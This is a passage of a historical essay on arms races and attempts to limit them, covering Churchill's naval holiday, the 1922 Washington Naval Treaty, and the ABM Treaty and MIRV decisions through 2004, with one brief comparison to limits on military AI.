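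Adopting late also put Germany at a disadvantage. During the Moroccan crisis of 1905–06, the German war minister, Karl von Einem, admitted to the kaiser that French artillery was still better and wanted to postpone any showdown until Germany had replaced its guns. Both halves of Paragraph 8 would have been good advice in 1898.

Russia's first quick-firing gun is the closest this case comes to premature deployment. Crude rubber rings absorbed some of its recoil. Kuropatkin feared that the carriage was unstable but rushed the gun into production anyway, and Russia built about 2,300 of them. His decision shows haste, but not necessarily that he skipped any tests. The gun's replacement, the M 1902, had a hydraulic brake but often broke down.

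### Whether the appeal changed the pace

In January 1899 Muraviev wrote that several powers had increased their armaments since the appeal. They had reasons to do so other than the appeal itself. Britain and France had nearly fought over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in autumn 1898, and Germany had passed a law that year to expand its navy. French factories were also making the 75mm field gun before Muraviev's envoys received the appeal.

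Stevenson does not connect any of the later decisions to hurry to the tsar's appeal. The kaiser insisted on a quick-firing gun after the 75mm proved itself in China in 1900, and Britain acted after Boer guns outperformed its own. The Moroccan crisis then led both countries to speed up. Einem concealed the German acceleration to avoid provoking France.

The appeal may have affected Russia itself. While Nicholas was considering the new guns, he agreed with relatives who wanted them that Russia must not seem unable to keep up. A government that has just complained publicly about the cost of weapons has more need to prove that it can pay. However, the War Ministry said it wanted quick-firers to avoid falling behind the Western armies, and that reason would have applied without any appeal. There is no sign that the admission slowed anyone down. It probably made no difference to the other powers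 and at most added a little to Russia's haste.

Lagging states did not always want a freeze. When governments were preparing for the second Hague conference, held in 1907, Germany was still replacing its field guns and had a much smaller navy than Britain. Yet it opposed even putting arms limits on the agenda, according to Duerr (2025). German officials said such limits could not be verified and that merely discussing them could cause new conflicts. Russia in 1898 had doubted that it could afford to catch up, while Germany in 1907 was paying to do so and expected to succeed. If that explains the difference, a laggard is most likely to propose a freeze when it is losing hope of catching up, which is also when the leaders have the least reason to agree.

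## Battleships: failure in 1912, agreement in 1922

When Germany refused to discuss arms limits in 1907, it was already racing Britain to build battleships. A year earlier the Royal Navy had completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten heavy guns instead of the usual four and could outrun any older battleship. Other navies copied it, and admirals began to measure fleets by how many "dreadnoughts" they had. They also counted battle cruisers, which were faster than battleships but had thinner armor. Both types were called capital ships.

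The *Dreadnought* gave Britain the new type of ship first, but it also made Britain's old battleships less valuable, and Britain had far more of these than Germany. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the navy), told the House of Commons that if every dreadnought in the world sank that night, Britain's naval superiority would be greater than it was (Hansard's official record, *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*). Britain might have lost its old lead even if it had waited, since the United States and Japan were already working on similar ships.

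Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval program, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. Many naval strategists believed a fleet of that size had an even chance in battle, and Tirpitz expected it to force Britain to treat Germany as an equal world power. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), a German law of 1906 provided for three large ships of the new kind a year, and another in 1908 raised the rate to four for the next four years. In 1909 the British public panicked over rumors that Germany was secretly building even faster, and the government responded by ordering a large shipbuilding program.

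Between 1908 and 1912 Britain launched 29 capital ships and Germany 17, according to Maurer (2014), a historian at the US Naval War College. Germany's naval budget almost doubled, and Britain's rose by more than 40%. Britain could raise new taxes more easily than Germany could, and it entered the war in 1914 with 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction, compared with Germany's 26. Germany had in effect lost the race soon after it began, but its naval leaders would not admit this.

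### A neutrality pledge in exchange for slower building

In early 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II asked for direct talks, and Britain sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin that February. Haldane told the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that Germany had every right to arm but that its arms were driving other countries together for their own security. He said Britain would lay down two ships for each one Germany added to its program. Bethmann took no offense. He said his admirals and generals were difficult, and Haldane answered that Britain's were at least as bad.

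The two men understood the security dilemma but disagreed about the terms for escaping it. Wilhelm was willing to delay some new ships and spread them over a longer period, but only as part of a political agreement. Bethmann's draft would have bound each country to "benevolent neutrality" if the other became entangled in a war. Haldane could not accept this, because Britain would have had to stand by if Germany attacked France and seized ports on the English Channel. Britain might also have had to break its treaties with Belgium, Portugal and Japan.

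The British cabinet offered a narrower promise, that Britain would neither make nor join an unprovoked attack on Germany. Langhorne (1971), in *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914*, reports that Bethmann rejected it on March 18 as "worthless to our purpose", and thinks Germany would have settled only for unconditional neutrality. A thesis, *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War*, puts more of the blame on Britain, arguing that Bethmann later asked for neutrality only in wars that the other side had started. But even that version would have left British ministers arguing over who the aggressor was while German troops advanced on Paris, and they did not think a reduction of a few battleships a year was worth that risk.

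The ships on offer also turned out to be a small part of the German plan. Wilhelm had given Haldane a confidential copy of the next navy law, which Haldane put in his pocket without studying. When Admiralty officials read it, they found large, unexpected increases in submarines, small craft and sailors.

### Churchill's building holiday

On the day that Bethmann rejected the British promise, Churchill made Germany a public offer in the Commons. He expected Germany to start three capital ships in 1913 and Britain to start five in reply. If Germany skipped its three, Britain would skip its five, and the two countries would take a year's "holiday" from building. Churchill stressed that this required no negotiation, because Britain would simply respond to whatever Germany did. Germany would save £6 million to £7 million.

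The holiday would have barely changed the balance between the two fleets. Suppose Britain has 32 dreadnoughts and Germany 20, the ratio of 16 to 10 that Churchill wanted to keep. If both build as planned, they end the year with 37 and 23, which is almost the same ratio, but Britain's lead grows from 12 ships to 14. Churchill argued in the same speech that the difference in number of ships matters more in battle than the ratio, so by his reasoning the holiday would have left Germany slightly better off.

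Building extra ships would have been worse for Germany, because Churchill had promised two new ships for each one that Germany added to its program. In the example, one extra German ship and two extra British ones would bring the totals to 21 and 34, and the German fleet would fall from 62.5% to 61.8% of the size of the British fleet. Tirpitz could reach two-thirds only if Britain got tired of paying. Some British critics objected to repeating the offer because it might encourage the Germans to think that Britain was tiring.

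Churchill tried again on March 26, 1913. He complained in *Mr. Churchill's Statement* (Hansard) that the great powers made their own fleets obsolete every year without becoming any safer. A 30-knot ship has no more advantage over a 27-knot ship than a 20-knot ship has over a 17-knot one, but it may cost twice as much. Yet he said any power that stood still while the others advanced would soon be "hopelessly outclassed". Paragraph 8 gives a very similar warning about slow adoption, but Churchill followed his with a proposal that everyone stop for twelve months. He called it an appeal from strength, not from a country "panting or lagging behind".

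He also called Germany's shipbuilding the "programme of causation" and Britain's the "programme of consequence". But the Royal Navy had introduced the *Dreadnought*, so a German listener could easily have reversed the labels.

### Why Germany refused

Wilhelm responded to the first offer by saying that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. After the second, Bethmann told the German parliament that he was waiting for formal proposals, while his government privately asked the British to stop raising the subject. Tirpitz said in February 1914 that he had read about the holiday only in the newspapers and that Germany would refuse it even if Britain proposed it officially.

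German leaders had domestic reasons to oppose the holiday that had little to do with misunderstanding Britain. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, became the largest party in parliament in 1912, and Tirpitz feared that the holiday would help them cut his budget. In 1913 he worried that parliament was warming to the idea. A year without orders could also have put shipyard workers out of work. German law fixed the size of the fleet and the date for completing it. A British naval attaché reported that going back on this law was "practically a constitutional impossibility", and that repeating the offer would only strengthen the navy's supporters.

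The terms were also vague. When a member of parliament asked Churchill in August 1913 to define the proposal in a way that might meet other powers' difficulties, he declined to add anything, according to Hansard (1913). In Manchester that October, he offered to put off four British ships in the coming year if Germany put off two. But The Spectator (1913) reported that he had excluded ships for Canada and any that Britain might need in the Mediterranean, so Germany had reason to wonder how many battleships Britain would still build during the holiday.

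Churchill had opponents at home too. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, thought any negotiation with "so unscrupulous an adversary" was highly dangerous. In the spring of 1914 Churchill hoped to meet Tirpitz at the Kiel regatta to discuss smaller battleships, fewer ships in home waters and mutual inspections to reduce spying. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, stopped the trip and suggested that naval attachés hold lower-level talks first, and war broke out that summer.

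The article in 1914-1918-online dismisses the talk of a naval holiday as propaganda, whereas Maurer thinks Churchill meant it. A memo Churchill wrote that May supports both views. He did not expect the Germans to agree, but he wanted to set out the proposal clearly in case circumstances changed. He also hoped that a German refusal would help him overcome his fellow Liberals' opposition to naval spending. An official who expects the other side to reject the remedy can therefore use an admission that the race is foolish to get money for more ships.

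### Whether the offers sped up the race

Five days after Churchill's 1913 speech, newspapers reported that Germany would spend an extra £4 million on military aircraft. The Conservative politician Bolton Eyres-Monsell told the Commons that if this was Germany's answer to the proposed naval holiday, it had come swiftly. Churchill asked whether Eyres-Monsell really supposed that Germany had made the plan since the speech (Hansard, 1913). Churchill was surely right that the plan was older, because five days is too short a time to design an air program.

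British construction did not jump either. Churchill measured it in "dreadnought months", multiplying the number of ships under construction by the months of work on each. The total rose from 91 in 1909–10 to 146 in 1911–12 and stayed there the following year. He expected it to fall to 134 in 1913–14. These figures change slowly because each ship took almost three years to build. Spending still rose because ships were becoming larger and more expensive, the navy needed more sailors, and it was switching to oil.

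Wilhelm wanted additional ships in 1914, but Tirpitz had concluded that they would only help Churchill stay ahead. Tirpitz asked for money to make the existing fleet readier for war, and Bethmann resisted. The offers annoyed German leaders and prevented no battleships from being built, but there is no sign that they caused Germany to build any extra ones.

### Hughes's scrapping list

By 1921 the German fleet was gone, and the United States, Britain and Japan were starting to compete. President Warren Harding invited the main victors of the First World War to Washington. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the talks on November 12 before an audience that included all of Congress and about four hundred journalists, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020).

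Hughes was making an old argument. In the printed speeches, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), he said that "one program inevitably leads to another" and that the arms race would last as long as countries could afford it. He read from the tsar's appeal of 1898 and pointed out that the Hague conferences had produced only resolutions, which had no effect on the race. He said that no country could be expected to stop alone, so all had to make sacrifices together.

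Then he told the delegates which ships he wanted to scrap. The United States would scrap most of its older battleships and 15 new capital ships, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Two of the new ships had been launched, and some were over 80% complete. Britain would cancel four large ships it was about to build and scrap many old ones. Japan would abandon its plans for eight more ships and scrap seven others, including the *Mutsu*, which was already afloat. Nobody would start a new capital ship for at least ten years. The Spectator (1921) put the total to be scrapped at 66 ships, which would leave Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10.

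Investors took the plan seriously. Within a week, shares in Japanese arms and shipping companies fell sharply.

### What the treaty required

The Japanese delegates wanted a fleet 70% as large as the American one and did not want to lose the battleship *Mutsu*. In the compromise, Japan accepted 60% and kept the *Mutsu*, scrapping the older *Settsu* instead. The United States could then finish two battleships that were more than 90% complete, and Britain, which had none under construction, could build two new ones, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site.

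Five countries signed the treaty on February 6, 1922. The limits below come from the official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924).

| Country | Capital ships it kept at first | Long-term limit on capital ships, in tons | Limit on aircraft carriers, in tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
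| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty's tables list 28 American, 24 British and 16 Japanese ships for scrapping. The British ships include the *Dreadnought* and four that the navy had not finished or even begun. Each country had six months after the treaty took effect to make these ships useless for war, for example by removing the guns, and another year to sink them, break them up or convert one into a target. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The ten-year holiday had a few exceptions, such as the two British battleships and a small number of French and Italian replacements.

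The 1922 agreement let countries improve their old ships, mainly to protect them against aircraft and submarines. It classed existing aircraft carriers as experimental, so their owners could replace them at any age. It also provided for a conference after eight years to consider changes in technology. A government could therefore correct an early mistake with a new kind of ship without breaking the agreement.

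Another article froze fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines or Guam, though it could in Hawaii. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan accepted it for Formosa and several island chains. The ban made the 60% figure more tolerable for Japan. An American fleet sailing to attack Japan would have had to fight thousands of miles from a good repair yard, while Japanese ships could return to nearby ports. In Jervis's terms, the ban shifted the balance toward defense, although it also made the Philippines harder for the United States to protect.

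### Why the rivals agreed this time

Churchill had offered to skip ships that nobody had started, whereas Hughes offered to destroy ships that American workers had nearly finished. The $330 million already spent could not be recovered, but the United States could have had a large modern fleet for the cost of completing them. A government planning to dominate the Pacific would have lost a lot by making the same offer, so it was a costly signal in Kydd's sense. It was also specific enough for the other delegations to check against their own lists the same evening.

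Money also mattered. In 1913 Britain was rich enough for Churchill to boast that it could bear the strain. In 1921 Harding spoke of a world "staggering with debt", and his voters wanted lower spending. In the arms race game, building had become more expensive for everyone.

Agreement had also become politically easier. The negotiating countries had recently fought on the same side, and none was asking another to stand aside while it conquered a neighbor. Under a companion treaty, the United States, Britain, France and Japan agreed to respect one another's Pacific islands and to confer if a dispute arose. That treaty also ended Britain's alliance with Japan. The political promise Germany wanted in 1912 would have endangered France, but the 1921 promises endangered no signatory in that way.

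Battleships were as easy to count as they had been in 1899, and nobody could copy one quickly. The treaty set up no inspectors, but it required governments to tell one another when they laid a keel and how large the ship would be. A false statement about a 35,000-ton ship would have been hard to maintain.

American code-breakers also helped. The cryptographer Herbert Yardley ran a secret office, nicknamed the Black Chamber, that had broken Japan's diplomatic code. According to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*, his team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months and learned the lowest ratio Japan would accept. Hughes could therefore hold out for 60% with little fear that the Japanese would walk away. He had settled most of his plan before the conference and changed it little afterward, so the cables don't explain it. But they did remove some of the uncertainty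 that drives arming in Baliga and Sjöström's game, and more reliably than a speech could, because the Japanese did not know their messages were being read.

### Cruisers, carriers and the end of the treaty

Hughes had also proposed limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the negotiators dropped them. The final treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at 8 inches, without limiting how many cruisers a country could build. When France ratified the treaty, it declared that the battleship ratios could not be extended to other kinds of ship.

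Navies soon began building cruisers up to the maximum size. Japanese admirals, who resented their 60% ratio in battleships, came to see heavy cruisers as a way to compensate and insisted on 70%. Another treaty, signed in London in 1930, finally limited cruisers for Britain, the United States and Japan. The signatories also extended the battleship holiday through 1936, according to the treaty text reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

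According to a U.S. Navy history, the treaty encouraged governments, perhaps unintentionally, to convert unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. All four are on the treaty's scrapping list. The two Japanese carriers took part in the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor.

Any signatory could leave at the end of 1936 if it gave two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes the agreement as only a truce in the contest for the Pacific. Within a year of the agreement's expiry, Japan had started building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, and the United States had started its first new battleship since the conference. Still, the agreement had kept the three largest navies out of a battleship race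 for about fifteen years.

### The speech or the limits

Churchill and Hughes said nearly the same thing about the naval race, but only Hughes got an agreement. Admitting the pressure is therefore not enough to bring restraint. The comparison doesn't prove that Hughes's scrapping list produced the agreement, because the budgets, the rivals and the political promises had all changed between 1913 and 1921.

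Cruisers provide a better comparison. The same governments heard the same speech about both types of ship in the same year, and they faced the same debts. They agreed to limit the number of battleships and stopped building them, but they set no limit on the number of cruisers and competed to build them. The limits were probably the main reason battleship building stopped, although the contrast exaggerates their effect, since some of the money and ambition that went into cruisers would have gone into battleships if the treaty had allowed it.

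Hughes's speech may have helped to win support for the limits. He explained that everyone had to stop at once because each program provokes the next, and by announcing the terms in public he made it embarrassing for any delegation to refuse. Churchill's public appeals had also embarrassed the Germans, but that only made them angrier.

Hughes did not try to limit naval aircraft. According to the American proposal, a ceiling would not be practical because navies could easily adapt special types of commercial plane. Limits on military AI have the same problem, and much commercial AI is easier to adapt than a plane.

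## Missile defense from 1967 to 2004

In a speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco on September 18, 1967, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara explained how an arms race feeds itself, at least as clearly as Churchill and Hughes had, and announced a new weapon. His subject was anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. The Soviet Union had begun to install some around Moscow.

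In the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara said the United States had held back from building a heavy nationwide ABM system because of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", in which the Soviets would add enough missiles to cancel the advantage. *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967) reported his figure of about $40 billion for such a system. McNamara said an enemy could defeat it by sending more warheads, real or dummy, than there were interceptors. Both countries could spend the money and end up no safer, like the two empires in Nicholson's railway memorandum.

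He then said that the United States would start producing a "thin" system by the end of the year, at a cost of $5 billion. He described it as a defense against China, which had tested its first nuclear device three years earlier. Pentagon sources told Gwertzman that China might have 10 to 50 crude intercontinental missiles by the mid-1970s. Those missiles could kill five to ten million Americans, or fewer than a million if the defense worked. A long-range interceptor called Spartan would meet the warheads a few hundred miles away, and a short-range one called Sprint would attack any that got through. Engineers had not yet tried to intercept anything with either.

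McNamara also warned of a "mad momentum" in the development of nuclear weapons. He predicted that people would press the government to turn the thin system he had just announced into a heavy one aimed at the Soviet Union, and said the country had to resist that pressure.

### Why McNamara announced a system he opposed

McNamara made the same argument in private. In the December 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he advised against a system to protect American cities from Soviet attack, because the Soviet Union "would be forced to react" by adding offensive missiles. The State Department's Office of the Historian records that he told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full anti-ballistic missile system, but that he still thought deployment was wrong.

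The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted the missile defense system and often argued that the Soviets already had one. They cited the Tallinn system, a group of Soviet installations, as proof of hostile intent, though American analysts could not tell at first whether it was meant to stop aircraft or missiles. Analysts later concluded that the Tallinn system was weak and posed no major threat to American retaliation, so part of the pressure to adopt missile defense came from a misreading.

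Johnson first tried to negotiate with the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, when they met at Glassboro, New Jersey, in the summer of 1967. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), Kosygin changed the subject whenever Johnson raised strategic weapons. The Soviets had fewer missiles and wanted to catch up before they bargained. Kosygin also said he saw nothing provocative in missile defense, the kind of misunderstanding that Jervis later described.

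After Glassboro, Johnson had little political room to refuse an ABM system. *Hidden Agendas and Missile Defenses* (Krepon, 2009) draws on the account of Morton Halperin, who worked in the Pentagon at the time. Halperin said that the ABM was becoming a symbol of military preparedness and that McNamara would not push his opposition to the point of breaking with the president. A defense against Chinese missiles let Johnson satisfy Congress and the chiefs, who could hope to expand it later, without directly challenging Moscow. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (Rostow, 1967) noted that the system would also protect Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, against Soviet attack.

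McNamara conceded in the speech that only "marginal grounds" supported the decision. Time's *The ABM* attributed the decision at least as much to domestic politics as to foreign threats, and repeated a joke that the system was a defense against Republicans.

### What the speech changed

The speech cannot have caused the decision to deploy, because Rostow's memo shows that by August 2 McNamara had already drafted a speech announcing the Chinese-oriented system. McNamara was using the speech to explain why the government should build so little.

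Few listeners were satisfied. Mendel Rivers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, hoped it was "not too late". Senator William Fulbright called the decision a failure of diplomacy and predicted that the thin system would soon become thick. According to Time's *The Missing Card*, Senate Majority Leader Mike Mansfield opposed a thick system but thought a thin one might lead to negotiations. The British defense minister, Denis Healey, privately told McNamara that even a system aimed at China could worsen the Soviet-American race, according to a declassified cable described in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr 2000).

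Over the next few years, the speech was more useful to opponents of missile defense than to supporters. Time called it "an arsenal of criticism". A senator who wanted to stop the program could quote the man who had announced it. Such an admission can therefore help domestic critics restrain a government even when it does not reassure a rival.

In *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967), an abridged text of the speech, McNamara says that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that 400 could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. But he adds that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case", a planning rule that made restraint harder. If both governments plan that way, each arms against forces that the other may never build.

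### Safeguard and the doubts about it

Richard Nixon took office in 1969, revised the missile defense program and renamed it Safeguard, which he wanted to have 12 sites. Opponents argued that the system was too complicated to work and would push the United States and the Soviet Union to build more missiles. In August 1969 the Senate rejected an amendment to stop it, with Vice President Spiro Agnew casting the tie-breaking vote.

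Experts inside the government had doubts too. Burr reports that even the contractors who designed the system believed its radars could not tell warheads from decoys. A panel of presidential science advisers found that Safeguard would only slightly increase the number of Minuteman missiles that survived a Soviet attack. Laurence Lynn, an aide to national security adviser Henry Kissinger, warned in January 1970 that critics could accuse the White House of "proceeding with a virtually worthless system".

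Lynn still favored building the system, partly because he thought it would strengthen the American position in arms talks. Kissinger agreed, and wrote on a memo about the advisers' findings that "we must get PSAC out of strategy", referring to the President's Science Advisory Committee. The government had the technical warnings it needed, but Kissinger and Lynn wanted the system for reasons that didn't depend on how well it would work.

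### The bargain in the 1972 treaty

The Soviets had changed their minds about missile defense by the time arms talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Their chief delegate, Vladimir Semenov, said that one side might fear the other's limited system would grow into one that made a first strike easier.

Even a weak missile defense could alarm an enemy. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one also has 300 interceptors. The interceptors would be of little use if the enemy attacked with all its missiles. But if the country with the interceptors struck first and destroyed 900 missiles, the enemy could fire only 100 back, and the interceptors might stop most of those. Fearing this, the enemy would have reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis.

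The United States proposed limiting each side to missile defenses around its capital, apparently expecting a refusal, and tried to back out when the Soviets accepted. In December 1970 Moscow offered a treaty on defenses alone. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes the case for accepting, which was that neither side would need more missiles to overcome tightly limited defenses. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972, along with a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles.

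In its analysis of the treaty for Nixon, the Department of State (1972) summarized the preamble. Effective limits on defenses would be an important factor in curbing the competition in offensive arms, and would make nuclear war less likely. This was McNamara's argument about action and reaction, which both governments had now accepted and attached to specific limits:

| Subject | Limit in 1972 |
|---|---|
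| Deployment areas | Two, one around the capital and one around a missile field, at least 1,300 km apart |
| Interceptors | 100 in each area, with 100 launchers |
| Test ranges | No more than 15 launchers in total |
| Sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems | No development, testing or deployment |
| Nationwide defense | None, and no "base" for one, such as a network of suitable radars |

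The negotiators also tried to keep either side from getting around these limits. Neither side could upgrade anti-aircraft missiles to stop long-range ballistic missiles, give an interceptor several independently guided warheads, or deploy new kinds of technology in place of interceptors, launchers or radars. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they would be less useful for defending the interior.

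A 1974 protocol reduced each country's permitted missile defense areas from two to one, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*. The Soviets kept the area around Moscow, and the Americans kept a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, because Congress refused to pay for a site around Washington. Each country could change its choice once. Congress soon closed the Grand Forks site, which was inactive from 1976.

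Each side checked the other with its own satellites and other surveillance equipment, which diplomats called "national technical means". Both promised not to interfere with this equipment or deliberately hide things from it. If one side saw something suspicious, it could ask about it in a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where the other could explain.

### Multiple warheads

The Interim Agreement did not limit multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), the weapon that arms controllers most wanted to stop. MIRVs let one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. Johnson had authorized the American program in January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet defenses. A country with 100 interceptors might stop 100 single-warhead missiles, but if each missile carried three warheads, at least 200 warheads would get through even if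 no interceptor missed.

MIRVs also made striking first more attractive. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in underground silos, and two warheads are enough to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 enemy missiles and has none left. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 100 by firing 20.

McNamara and the State Department thought early on that American MIRVs would force the Soviets to build their own, and in January 1967 the department's experts drafted a ban on testing new weapons. In 1969 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a US government body, considered a Soviet force of 400 large missiles with eight warheads each. That force could fire 3,200 warheads at the Minuteman missiles, and Safeguard had a few hundred interceptors to stop them.

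That summer a House subcommittee held hearings on resolutions, sponsored by 113 members, that called for a freeze on testing and deployment. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) sets out both sides. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, testified that American MIRVs were stabilizing because they ensured that American missiles could retaliate, while Soviet MIRVs were destabilizing to the extent that the Soviets aimed them at Minuteman. He also called Safeguard stabilizing, because it protected missiles, and the Moscow system destabilizing, because it protected a city. But the Pentagon was also trying to make its submarine-launched MIRVs more accurate against "hard targets", and several witnesses said this would look to the Soviets like preparation for a first strike.

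The subcommittee warned of a "point of no return". Each side could watch the other's flight tests from a distance, but once the missiles were in their silos, only an on-site inspection could show how many warheads each one carried. A freeze therefore had to come before either side had tested MIRVs enough to trust them. The argument assumed that neither military would deploy MIRVs it had not properly tested. Halting the tests would not reliably have stopped a government that was willing to deploy them prematurely.

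### The missed moratorium

In June 1969 Gerard Smith, who directed the arms control agency and would lead the American negotiators, proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by building no more launchers and banning both MIRVs and ABMs. By then the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more over the next year. Smith warned that if negotiators left a weapon unrestricted, they would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Navies had similarly shifted their competition to cruisers after 1922.

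The Joint Chiefs objected that a moratorium required them to trust an unpredictable adversary. Wheeler told the secretary of defense in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* that a limit on technology was "neither desirable nor feasible" and could stop the United States from developing protection against cheating. Witnesses before the House subcommittee suggested that the Soviets might cheat by releasing only one warhead in each test, or by surrounding the test with metallic chaff to confuse American radar.

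Nixon forbade Smith to present the proposal. Neither side raised MIRVs at Helsinki. In April 1970, under pressure from Congress, the Americans offered to ban MIRV testing and deployment, but not production, and demanded on-site inspections. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment, but not testing, and refused inspections. The American offer would have let the United States, which had done more testing, keep manufacturing MIRVs, while the Soviet offer would have let the Soviet Union keep testing until it caught up. Kieninger concludes from the American records that Kissinger added the inspections so that Moscow would reject the offer.

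Historians disagree about how much was lost. Kieninger blames Nixon and Kissinger, who wanted a technological lead and misjudged how quickly the Soviets would erase it. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's plan. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Krepon argues that hard-liners in both capitals wanted MIRVs and arranged the talks to avoid a ban. He thinks verification was not the deciding problem, because the United States could have monitored a halt in flight tests without inspections.

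Krepon gives more weight to the Soviet buildup and to American plans for destroying Soviet missiles in their silos. The Soviets were producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks, while the Americans had stopped adding launchers. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, later wrote that MIRVs were the only feasible response when many in Congress were hostile to military spending. They cost an estimated $10 billion to $20 billion, but Laird thought the alternative was an expensive expansion of the missile force. William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger, regretted the decision but doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on ABMs.

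The American lead in warheads did not last. In 1972 a White House official wrote that the American missiles allowed under the agreement carried about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviets. The Soviets began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles. According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, a couple of hundred accurate MIRVed Soviet missiles could have destroyed the Minuteman force in a surprise attack. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" earlier. Krepon does not believe this excuse, because everyone involved had known what would happen.

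### Why one limit held and the other failed

ABMs and MIRVs make a good comparison because the same two governments discussed them in the same talks, and American officials had warned about both.

| | ABMs | MIRVs |
|---|---|---|
| **Did critics expect the weapon to work?** | Many did not | Yes |
| **Could satellites check a limit after deployment?** | Yes, mostly by watching radars and launchers | No |
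| **Who was ahead in 1969?** | The Soviets had a system around Moscow | The Americans led in testing |
| **What did each side give up?** | A costly defense that an enemy could probably overwhelm | Nothing |

The warnings about MIRVs were, if anything, more specific, but the two governments kept MIRVs, which everybody expected to work, and gave up ABMs, whose value was in doubt. Nixon expected to gain from MIRVs and expected little from an ABM system that Congress was already cutting. In the arms race game, m, the advantage of building alone, looked large for MIRVs and small for ABMs.

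The treaty also slowed the offensive race less than its preamble had promised. The United States publicly justified MIRVs mainly as a way to get past Soviet defenses, but it kept deploying them after the treaty had nearly eliminated those defenses. Burr thinks the treaty prevented a race in defenses and may have slowed the offensive race slightly. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group, disputes the broader idea that American weapons set off Soviet ones. It says this idea goes largely unchallenged because so few people know the Cold War history. The Soviet buildup partly supports the objection. The United States stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles, while the Soviets went on to an agreed ceiling of 1,607. Whether the Soviets were reacting to the existing American lead or pursuing their own aims, American restraint in numbers did not lead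 them to show restraint.

### Leaving the treaty to build in Alaska

The limits on defenses lasted 30 years. In January 2000 Bill Clinton's administration asked Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could base 100 interceptors in Alaska. Russia did not agree, and in September Clinton postponed the decision to deploy. George W. Bush had campaigned on building missile defenses as early as possible. In May 2001, as president, he said the question was when to deploy them, not whether.

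The Pentagon soon planned a site at Fort Greely, Alaska, with up to five interceptors. It called it a test site but said it might use the interceptors in an emergency. A Pentagon review found that some planned tests could violate the treaty. On December 13, 2001, Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. He said leaving would allow the research and testing needed to find out whether a workable defense was possible.

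The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on June 13, 2002. The next day Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the silos in Alaska would be built by 2004, for testing and to give the country an emergency defense. Russia responded to the withdrawal by abandoning START II, a treaty that would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles but had never taken effect. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, but said it did not threaten Russia, which could overcome any new defense.

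In December 2002 Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding interceptors in 2004. The interceptors carried no nuclear explosive and had to collide with a warhead in space. Days before the order, one had missed in a test because the part that strikes the target failed to separate from its rocket. By then the program had hit the target in five of eight attempts since 1999. Those tests used a substitute rocket and a target carrying a beacon, so they showed that a collision was possible under favorable conditions but did not test the complete system.

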